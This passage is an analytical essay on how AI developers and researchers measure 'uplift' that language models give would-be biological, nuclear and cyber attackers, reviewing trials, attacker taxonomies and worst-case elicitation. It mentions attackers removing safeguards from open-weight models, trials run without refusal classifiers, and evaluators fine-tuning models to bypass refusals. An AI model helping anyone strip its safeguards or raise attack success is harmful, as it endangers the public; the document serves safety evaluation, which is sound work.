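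The Forum found the risk hard to assess, partly because developers can't see the classified information needed to write a realistic test. There is also little specifically nuclear knowledge to test for. The main obstacle for most would-be bomb-makers is getting the material, and the skills needed to break into a nuclear site are much the same as for other infrastructure. The Forum suggests that testing the sites' defences may be more useful than testing the models' abilities. It also found no agreement on which further safeguards are needed or which industry should provide them.

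Case Lackner and Kara go further and expect the work to fall disproportionately on the nuclear side. This conclusion suits AI developers, whose industry body paid for the workshops, but it also has good independent support, because attackers can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download. Neither report includes a test of any model, so both are best read as early expert opinion.

The design basis threat already accounts for some of what worried the experts. Its attackers know which equipment to destroy and may have help from an insider, so learning where to go from an AI model wouldn't make them stronger than the attackers the plant must already be able to defeat. A model could help more groups reach that level, though, and the public description doesn't cover how many groups might try.

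Cyberattack is a bigger gap, since the public rule has no measure of cyber skill comparable to a number of attackers or the size of a bomb. Case Lackner and Kara warn that a model could write code to disable the sensors around a site in support of a physical assault, although they expect attackers would still need to get inside the highest-risk sites. They advise against relying on a static checklist, because a new model could improve attackers' cyber skill without adding people or weapons to the attack.

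## Why the help an AI gives an attacker is hard to specify

An AI model changes an attacker's chance of success by an amount that depends on who they are, what they attempt, how long they have and what else they can use. By contrast, a physical security planner can write down a number of attackers, a list of weapons and the size of a vehicle bomb.

### Two ways to write uplift

Suppose actor *a* attempts task *k* within time *t*, using tools *b*. Let p₀ be the chance of success with those tools alone, and p₁ the chance with the same tools plus the model. Uplift is then

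U(a, k, t, b) = p₁ − p₀.

A novice who would succeed 2% of the time without the model and 12% of the time with it has an uplift of ten percentage points. The actor, task, time and other tools must be the same in both cases. If the novice also had an extra month when using the model, the difference would include the effect of the extra time.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to divide performance with AI by performance without it. For the novice this ratio is 6, and a ratio of 1 means no gain. Because the ratio has no units, evaluators can compare a test scored by accuracy with one scored by speed.

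The ratio becomes infinite when the unaided score is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given someone a new capability, which calls for the closest scrutiny. But a rise from zero to one in a million produces the same infinite ratio as a rise from zero to 90%. Evaluators also can't confirm that the unaided chance of success is exactly zero, because they only see that nobody in a group succeeded. If the true rate were 14%, a group of twenty people would have no successes about 5% of the time.

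The ratio also has a ceiling for skilled people, because success cannot exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of five as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be designed to detect, but anyone who already succeeds more than 20% of the time cannot reach it. The difference understates gains that start from a very low success rate. A rise from 0.01% to 1% counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 51%, even though the first rise makes success a hundred times more likely. Evaluators who publish both p₀ and p₁ let readers calculate either measure.

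### A relation between a model and a person

An evaluator can't use a figure such as "ten points of uplift" without knowing who gained the ten points, at what task and compared with what. The weight of a bomb, by contrast, is the same whoever carries it, so planners who learn that attackers have a bigger one can work out how much stronger a barrier must be.

Developers often don't specify what kind of attacker they have in mind. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker in twelve companies' safety policies. For biological and similar weapons, Amazon's policy refers to someone who isn't a subject-matter expert, G42's to a person with introductory biology, and Anthropic's to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia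 described no attacker. The most exact description came from the start-up Magic, whose policy on cyberattacks assumes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power.

Two companies could both report "low uplift for novices" after testing people with very different abilities. As Zhang notes, each would be measuring uplift from a different baseline.

### Who gains most

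A site prepared for the strongest attackers on the planners' list is also prepared for weaker ones, but uplift doesn't consistently increase with an attacker's skill. A beginner may not know enough to use a model's answers, and an expert may not need them, so attackers with intermediate skill can gain the most.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates how many people could carry out the laboratory step of an attack with a known virus. It counts only people who could afford the equipment. "Science graduates" means people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The last three columns follow from the report's figures.

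| Group | People worldwide | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Ratio | Gain in points | Additional people able to do the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 | 30,000 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 million |

The graduates gain the most by ratio, while the PhDs gain the most in percentage points. The graduates also account for the most additional people, with the "others" close behind.

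Nobody has measured the chances of completing the step with AI. Righetti imagines a model that enables another 10% of graduates to complete it in a three-month trial, and considers what would follow. He assumes that such a model would double the chances for PhDs, who are already skilled.

The chances without AI are also very uncertain, and this uncertainty affects the ratio much more than the difference. Righetti's 90% range for graduates runs from 0.1% to 4%. Adding ten percentage points to the bottom of that range gives a ratio of 101, and adding them to the top gives 3.5. For the "others", his summary uses 0.1% but a more detailed table has 0.05%, which would raise their ratio to 20 and put them ahead of the graduates. He also cites a panel of twelve experts who put the chance for highly skilled people at 55–75%. If they were right, AI couldn't double that chance, because the result would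 exceed 100%.

An attacker's chance of success depends on persistence as well as training. In a survey that Righetti uses, the median estimate of a graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. But he estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers who put in one month would continue for three, and 8% for a year. A model that helped only people who had already worked for a year would therefore help few of these attackers. A three-month trial could also overstate the gain from using a model, unless the participants gave up as readily as real attackers would.

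### Which group the worst case should assume

PhDs have the best chance of success both with and without AI, so someone planning physical security would prepare for them and expect those defenses to cover everyone else. Righetti's estimates suggest that the same approach could mislead an AI developer. He thinks PhDs are about ten times as likely as graduates to attempt such an attack, partly because they are more aware of the possibility. If we multiply his central estimates for each group's size, skill and willingness, PhDs make up more than two-thirds of the capable people who would try in a given year without AI. With AI, their share falls to about a fifth, while the graduates' share rises to around 60%.

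The choice of group therefore depends on what the worst case is for. To set an upper bound on the harm, evaluators should assume whichever attacker could do the most damage with the model's help, probably an expert team or a state. To find out what difference the model makes, they should assume the group that adds the largest number of capable and willing attackers, which in this example is the graduates. Righetti studied lone attackers partly because they are among the least able today, so AI could make the most difference to them. He regards his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

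A developer that wants to know both things needs at least two attackers, since a test with experts doesn't cover novices.

### One bottleneck among several

At a nuclear site, planners can add up the minutes that each barrier costs the attackers. A tool that takes ten minutes off one barrier saves ten minutes, whatever the other barriers are. In an attack with several uncertain steps, the chances multiply instead. If sᵢ is the chance of completing step i after completing the earlier ones, the chance of completing the whole attack is

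p = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

Suppose an attack has two steps and an attacker has a 10% chance of completing each, or 1% overall. A model that raises only one of these chances to 50% raises the overall chance to 5%, a gain of four percentage points. If it raises both to 50%, the overall chance is 25%, a gain of 24 points. Evaluators who measured the gain from each step separately and added the results would expect eight points and miss two-thirds of the effect.

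Most of the obstacles to an attack may also be ones the model can't help with. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that explains uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuges. An attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, so if the chance of getting centrifuges is zero, the explanation leaves the overall chance at zero.

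Biological attacks are probably less clear-cut. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that no single technical obstacle stops every attempt, and that removing any one wouldn't guarantee success. He estimates that between a quarter and a third of graduates who could do the laboratory step would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory. (His summary table labels this as the share who would be stopped, but his totals fit only if it is the share who would get through.) On that estimate, the rise from 1% to 11% in the laboratory becomes a rise from about 0.3% to 3% for both stages together. The ratio is still 11, but the gain falls from ten percentage points to about three.

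Even this assumes that people who need the model's help in the laboratory are as good at the work outside it as those who need no help. They may well be worse, since a graduate who succeeds alone today is probably unusually able or determined. Righetti assumes that the model's help outside the laboratory exactly offsets their lower ability. This keeps his calculation simple, but a model could be good at teaching laboratory work and poor at helping with planning.

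### A moving baseline

An uplift figure goes out of date much faster than the public description of the attacker that US nuclear plants must defeat, because the tools available without the model keep improving. The nuclear description has changed little since 2007, and a plant's guards can still train against it.

Suppose a graduate has a 1% chance of completing a task with an internet search. Four models are then released one after another, and each raises that chance by three percentage points. If each developer compares its model with the best earlier one and acts only on gains of five points or more, none of them acts, and the graduate ends up with a 13% chance. If they compared each model with the original internet search instead, the second model would be the first to prompt action, with a gain of six points. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to measure each year, because evaluators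 have to find people who work without tools that everyone else now uses.

The choice of baseline matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Zhang reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. But open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same as gpt-oss-120b, so it added little on this test compared with them, though it may have added more compared with an internet search. Unlike a closed model, an open-weight model can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded it, so each open release raises the baseline permanently.

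Other technology can also change the baseline. Righetti notes that progress in synthetic biology and laboratory automation could make the laboratory step easier without help from AI.

### A model that improves after the test

People keep finding ways to get more out of an AI model, whereas a rifle doesn't become more powerful after planners list it as a threat. Vaccaro and colleagues list five things that can increase the help a model gives: user training, added software and workflows, more computing power for each answer, further training of the model on relevant material, and repeated practice. A trial measures uplift for one combination of these. Someone who has downloaded the model can later use it with tools that didn't exist at the time of the trial.

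How much a model helps an attacker also depends on the attacker's skill with AI, which Zhang separates from knowledge of the field. Two chemists with the same training have the same chance of success without a model, but their chances with one may differ greatly if the first can only type questions into a chat window and the second can retrain the model. Evaluators must therefore specify both kinds of skill, since an attacker may be strong in one and weak in the other.

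### Gains that leave the success rate unchanged

A model can make an attacker more dangerous without improving the chance that any one attempt succeeds. Suppose an attempt takes six months and succeeds 10% of the time. If a model cuts the work to two weeks and the chance of success stays at 10%, the attacker can make 13 attempts in six months. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises to about 75%. The model's uplift over six months is therefore about 65 percentage points, even though its uplift per attempt is zero.

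CSIS lists speed, scale, reliability and concealment as ways a capability can become significantly more dangerous. Meta's policy, as Zhang quotes it, describes one cyber capability almost entirely by the money and time it saves on work that would take experts a month or more. Concealment can matter just as much. According to figures from the security company Mandiant that Zhang cites, the median intruder in 2025 had been inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed. A model that doubled this time would give intruders far more opportunity to do damage, even if it didn't help them get in.

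Planners of physical security can measure both speed and stealth in units of time, because both affect whether the attackers finish before enough guards arrive. Evaluators can similarly combine the two by defining the task more broadly, for example as at least one undetected success within six months, but this is much harder to test than a single attempt.

It also leaves out people who would never have tried without the model. Righetti assumes that graduates would be twice as likely to attempt an attack if they knew AI had improved their chances. Neither p₀ nor p₁ includes that increase, because both describe people who are already trying.

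### The ladder and the gate

Carter Musheno's CSIS essay uses a metaphor to keep track of these differences. A gate is the point where a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard the outcome is for that actor to reach, not how bad it would be. The actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, equipment, materials and contacts, and AI can add some of the missing rungs.

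Musheno wants evaluators to record:

- the harmful outcome and the threshold for it;
- the actor, and the resources the actor already has;
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens;
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise;
- the human work and physical obstacles that remain;
- whether the same capability could also help defenders.

The last item has no close equivalent in a list of an attacker's weapons. A model that finds flaws in software can also help the software's owner repair them, so the net effect depends on whether the attacker or the owner uses it first.

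This is a useful checklist that would have exposed most of the omissions in the companies' policies, but it doesn't produce a measurement. It sets no probability for "feasible", so it's unclear whether an attack counts as feasible for a PhD with a 20% chance of success, or for a graduate with an 11% chance. The ladder image can also suggest that enough of one resource can replace another, which is false if the missing resource is enriched uranium. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Evaluators can recruit novices and experts for such a trial, but a state is unlikely to let its weapons programme take part.

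### A taxonomy of attackers

Zhang proposes a standard form that evaluators would fill in before testing, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. The form is meant especially for open-weight models. It describes an attacker by six attributes, each with five levels except infrastructure, which has four.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Expands what anyone can do with AI |
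| Knowledge of the field | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One to four people doing everything | An institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | More than six months |

Two of Zhang's examples show why a single label such as "moderately capable" is too vague. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone for months with access to a university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals with money and rented infrastructure but little knowledge of their targets. The researcher mainly needs help with planning, so evaluators should recruit people with expertise and test how much the AI helps them plan. The criminals need information about their targets and want results within a week.

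Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to the list of attributes in a design basis threat, but like the other remedies, it doesn't tell evaluators which attacker to choose. The levels allow 12,500 combinations, and past cases support both low and high levels. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe that Zhang uses to set the levels for money, nearly all cost less than $50,000, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's nerve agent programme cost about $69 million in today's money. An evaluator looking for a typical attacker would choose a low level, and one looking for an upper bound would choose the highest.

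The levels may also be hard to apply consistently. Zhang places the researcher at the second level of AI skill, which means running one's own model, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer products, which fits the lowest level. Zhang also describes the criminals' fluency as "intermediate" but lists it as "advanced" in their profile. If the taxonomy's own examples can be off by a level, evaluators at different companies probably won't agree either. Asking several of them to classify the same attackers independently would test this.

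A completed profile also leaves the uplift formula incomplete, because it specifies the actor and the time but not the task or the other AI models that the actor could use.

### Fixed tiers

A simpler remedy is for all developers to test against the same few attacker profiles, such as a novice, a moderately skilled person and an expert team. Testing three profiles is much less expensive than testing thousands, and developers could compare results for the same profile across companies and over time.

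Companies define tiers of attacker skill differently, so their tiers aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, while G42's person with introductory biology might have no degree. Righetti estimates that a science graduate is ten times as likely as someone in the "others" group to complete the laboratory step unaided. Two companies could therefore test "novices" whose chances of completing that step unaided differ by a factor of ten.

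People within a tier also vary a lot. Some of Righetti's experts stressed that one beginner might need years to learn what another picks up quickly. An average over the tier would hide the few who come close to succeeding alone, and a little help may matter most to them.

The five levels of cyber attacker that Halstead and Righetti adapted from RAND avoid some of this vagueness by specifying a number of people, a budget and a length of time for each. Fixed tiers would work better with that much detail and a dated list of the tools in the baseline. Developers could then add a more specific profile when they had reason to worry about an attacker who falls between tiers.

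### "Uplift" in safety arguments

The word "uplift" can mean one thing in a safety claim and another in the evidence for it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, which includes the claim that the system "would not uplift threat actors" using conventional attacks in any realistic setting. Read literally, this rules out any improvement for anyone. But the template counts uplift only when an attacker moves from one tier of skill to the next. A novice could improve a great deal and still fall short of an apprentice, and the test would then find no uplift even though p₁ − p₀ was well above zero.

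Other safety documents use "uplift", or near-synonyms, for other quantities. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track whether models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and Anthropic's to find out whether they "significantly help". Neither phrase includes a number. A developer could measure how much a model improves answers on a written test, call the improvement uplift, and then draw a conclusion about completed attacks, even though the test covered only one step.

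Such a change of meaning adds a doubtful step to the argument, and it takes only a few to undermine it. Barrett and colleagues analysed a fragment of the cyber safety case with seven components. They found that if the components were independent, the developer would need 99.3% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the whole fragment.

A developer can avoid the ambiguity by stating its claim in full. For example, it could claim that science graduates who have three months and can use any AI model already free to download would complete a named laboratory task at most two percentage points more often if they also had the new model. A reader could then see which attackers, tasks and tools the claim leaves out.

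## What uplift experiments have measured

Uplift trials compare people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools. The main trials so far have covered biology and cyberattacks. They estimate the average gain for volunteers over a few hours or weeks, but an upper bound on harm depends on what the most able and persistent attackers could do with the best model they can get.

### Planning a biological attack

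*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the trial that came closest to the planning of a physical attack. It used models from the summer of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. RAND had teams of three researchers play the attackers and write operational plans. Each of four scenarios specified the attackers' aims, the location, the targeted population and the available resources. The attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Each member could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

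Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws) for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean (the square root of their product), which suits an attack that fails if either its biology or its operations fail. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3, rather than the ordinary average of 5.

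Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans for a biological attack written with and without a model. Vaccaro and colleagues calculate that teams with a model scored 0.94 times as high as teams without one. But only four teams worked without a model, and Mouton and colleagues think differences in skill between teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. They concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time, but they didn't measure how far beyond.

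RAND also ran three extra teams whose members had little or no experience in biology. According to a summary by AI CERTs, one of these teams, whose members were highly experienced with language models, scored highest of all. If that is right, its score is more relevant to a worst case than the average is. The result could also be luck, since one of the fifteen teams had to come first.

### Odds and probabilities

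Later models helped people much more with written work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If the probability of success is p, the odds are p / (1 − p). When a model multiplies the odds by R, an unaided chance p₀ becomes

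p₁ = R p₀ / (1 − p₀ + R p₀).

With R at 4.7, the gain depends heavily on how many people succeed without the model.

| Chance without the model | Chance with it | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 | 24 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 |
| 80% | 95% | 1.2 | 15 |

Transformer's wording is roughly right only if very few people succeed unaided. The institute doesn't give the unaided success rate alongside the 4.7, so readers can't tell which row applies. Even with an unaided rate of 10%, the confidence interval would allow a success rate anywhere from 24% to 47% with the model. CSIS also notes that the study is evidence about writing a protocol, not about producing a virus.

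*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or about three and a half times as high.

The study used eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer. Ten people without a scientific or technical background did the six written sets over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who could program, did the longer coding and problem-solving tasks, usually one each. Ten people are too few to show how much the gain from using models on the written sets varies from person to person.

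On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts without models scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models didn't help on one virology task for which everyone received the published paper describing the method. Novices scored 58.2% on that task without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper removed the need to search for the right literature. This result is also less reliable because the models sometimes refused to help and the instructions were missing a section.

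### When the person holds the model back

Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift trial include a test of the model alone, and propose a second ratio to go with uplift:

S = (person with model) / max(person alone, model alone).

If S is above 1, the two together do better than either would alone. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, assisted novices scored 25.3% and a model alone scored 49.2%, so S was about 0.5. On the biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%, so S was at most about 1.3.

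When S is below 1, the measured uplift understates what an attacker could get by copying the model's answers. For an upper bound, evaluators should therefore use the higher of the assisted score and the model's own score.

### From the screen to the laboratory

Far fewer trials have tested whether people can do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest so far. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, also made the earlier estimates of how many people could do the laboratory step of an attack.

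The researchers randomly divided 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Staff set objectives but gave no protocols or technical instruction. Participants were given five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

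Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial was too small for a more precise estimate because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw without models, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

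The same counts are consistent with anything from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about seven. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably added less for these novices in eight weeks than the ten points Righetti imagined a model adding for science graduates. But a gain of seven points among his 20 million graduates would mean 1.4 million more people able to do the work.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They added this analysis because few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test would be. The estimate does fit the data on partial progress, where a larger share of the group with AI access than of the group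 without it completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

Zhang and colleagues' participants used some of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Those models more than tripled novices' accuracy on written questions but made a modest difference, if any, in the laboratory. The volunteers and tasks differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a score on written questions as a forecast of laboratory success.

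### What developers' own tests leave out

Developers can't run an eight-week laboratory trial for every release, so they rely mostly on quicker tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written after the release of Claude Opus 4, reviewed the biological tests of eight companies. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI knew of no published information on biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

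Models already scored close to full marks on most publicly described question sets. Epoch AI argues that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because such questions leave out most of the difficulties of real work.

Some developers have also run trials with people. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the published results, most of which concern written work. The ratio is again performance with the model divided by performance without it.

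| Developer and task | Participants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research tasks related to biological threats | 100 | 1.15 (not significant) |
| Anthropic, plans to acquire a biological weapon, first trial | Not given | 2.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (significant) |
| Anthropic, the same kind of plan, later trial | Not given | 1.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.7 with Sonnet 4 (neither significant), 2.5 with Opus 4 (significant) |
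| Anthropic, reconstructing a virus | Not given | 1.32 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 with Opus 4, 1.97 with Opus 4.5 |
| Meta, a cybersecurity challenge | 62 | No figure (not significant) |

Anthropic's ratios rise with newer models, but they aren't very stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in another of the same kind.

Epoch AI also found Anthropic's threshold hard to interpret. In the Opus 4 trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. That is 125%, which would be impossible to reach if the maximum score were 100%, and Anthropic hadn't stated the maximum. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, because the tests couldn't rule out a serious risk.

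### The sceptics' point about physical work

People who doubt that chatbots will lead to biological attacks have two main objections to these tests. One is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn only by doing it. The other is that attackers need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention.

Epoch AI accepts that developers' tests mostly miss both obstacles but isn't sure how much they matter. Expert virologists don't seem to consider hands-on skill much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

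The later trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports both sides. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as the sceptics might have predicted, since a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. But growing cells was supposed to be difficult because it relies on such techniques, and 55% of the people with only the internet and 69% of those with models managed it.

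Some of the difficulty elsewhere had little to do with manual skill. In a DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These errors came from a lack of knowledge, and a better model might not make them. Written tests did overstate what novices could do in a laboratory, as sceptics had argued, but part of the gap came from a weakness that developers are likely to fix.

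The trial can't settle the objection about equipment, because participants were given a working laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials. Epoch AI had warned that such a set-up can overstate uplift, because it removes an obstacle that real attackers face. It also warned that trials can understate uplift, because real attackers may have more time and determination than participants do.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the cell-growing task, the only one with enough successes to check. Where the link does exist, it may be only because more determined people both ask more questions and finish more work.

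### Trials with cyberattacks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at RAND for the institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them using AI, attempted three simulated attacks. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical skills. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, and neither was the gain in speed.

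Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, which leaves a large gap in the evidence on worst cases. When nearly everyone in both groups fails, the measured uplift is close to zero even if the model helped people reach the last step.

Novices gained the most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If so, a model could increase the number of attackers and how often they try.

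Safeguards may have reduced the gains. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. An attacker using a model without safeguards wouldn't lose time this way. By contrast, about 90% of the assisted novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology study gave no sign of trouble with safeguards.

### Average volunteers and exceptional attackers

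A trial of this size will usually include none of the people who matter most to an upper bound. Suppose one science graduate in a thousand could do the laboratory work for an attack with a model but not without it. A group of 77 graduates would have only about a 7% chance of including at least one such person, but Righetti's 20 million would include 20,000 of them.

Volunteers also have less reason to persist than an attacker does. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. Hong and colleagues' participants couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions and had to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

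Evaluators could learn more about worst cases by recruiting unusually able people, paying them for success and giving them more time. They could also report the best results alongside the average, as Zhang and colleagues partly do by showing the scores of the better half of participants. The best result in a small group is noisy, as the RAND planning exercise showed, so evaluators would need to repeat the test before relying on it.

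Trials with novices also don't measure how much AI helps experts. CSIS describes research from August 2026 in which scientists used specialised AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't measure uplift, but no one would have predicted a result like this from trials with novices.

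### How much a null result excludes

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that people running safety trials should worry more about missing a real effect than about raising a false alarm. They want each trial to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also want researchers who claim that a model is safe to show that the whole plausible range of effects lies within limits set beforehand, because a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't establish this.

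How large a trial must be depends on the effect it has to rule out. If 6.6% of people succeed unaided, about 56 people with the model and 56 without it are enough to detect a fivefold increase, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was larger than that, and its interval excludes a fivefold increase. Detecting a doubling with the same confidence would require about 530 people in each group, roughly seven times as many as that trial had. A null result from a trial of ordinary size can therefore rule out a dramatic effect but not a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people might attempt the attack.

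David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe (quoted in Zhang's master's project on attacker profiles). This fairly describes the uplift trials run so far, but it is slightly too strong for uplift trials in general, since a large enough trial could show that one model gives one kind of attacker little help on one task.

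### Results about older models

Even a well-designed trial tests models that are out of date by the time its results are published. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published results for models from mid-2025. Aguirre and colleagues published in May 2026, a month after Claude Mythos Preview had completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network. The newest model in any of the trials above is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. No randomised laboratory trial with a model released in 2026 appears to have been published.

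Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift instead of measuring it for every new model. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how uplift varies with a model's scores on standard tests, then predict a new model's uplift from its scores alone. They would run a new trial only if the forecast crossed a set limit or as a spot check.

Forecasting uplift from standard test scores would be quick and cheap, but there are few trials to base the forecasts on, and those trials measured different things. Many of the tests also no longer distinguish between strong models. If two models both get nearly full marks, their forecast uplift will be nearly the same, even if one would be much more useful in a laboratory.

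## Testing as the strongest plausible attacker

Uplift trials take months, and volunteers are poor stand-ins for the most capable attackers. Evaluators can avoid both problems by acting as the attacker themselves. They get the best performance they can from the model, then argue that no attacker within scope would do better. If the model still falls short of a dangerous level, they don't need to know how much it would help a typical novice.

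Evaluators also use worst-case reasoning after they have chosen an attack, to ask how much help anyone could get from the model in carrying it out.

### When the inference holds

Let c(x) be the model's score on a test when someone uses it by method x. A method includes any further training, the supporting software and the number of attempts. Evaluators try a set of methods E, and attackers could use a set A. The evaluators' best score is an upper bound on the attackers' best score if

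max { c(x) : x ∈ A } ≤ max { c(x) : x ∈ E }.

Evaluators can't check this directly without trying everything an attacker might try. They have to argue for it from four conditions:

1. They are at least as skilled as the attackers.
2. They spend at least as much money and time.
3. They have the same access to the model, or better.
4. Nobody finds a better method after the test.

The developer of a closed model can meet the first three for most attackers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that misuse evaluations can work in principle if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. For example, evaluators may have a version of the model without safety training or be able to train the model further. This advantage lasts only while the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make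 up the trained model) secret. Once the weights are public, attackers are on "essentially the same footing" as evaluators.

Open weights also make the fourth condition more important, because the developer can't restrict access if someone later finds a better method.

If experts with a large budget can't bring a model to a dangerous level, a novice almost certainly can't either. But a novice might still fail where experts succeed, so the developer may need an uplift trial to find out.

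### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, developers usually estimated the risk of an open-weight model by checking how often it refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method tests the model as released, but a determined attacker would modify it. On one of the paper's biology tests, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure the model's knowledge of biology.

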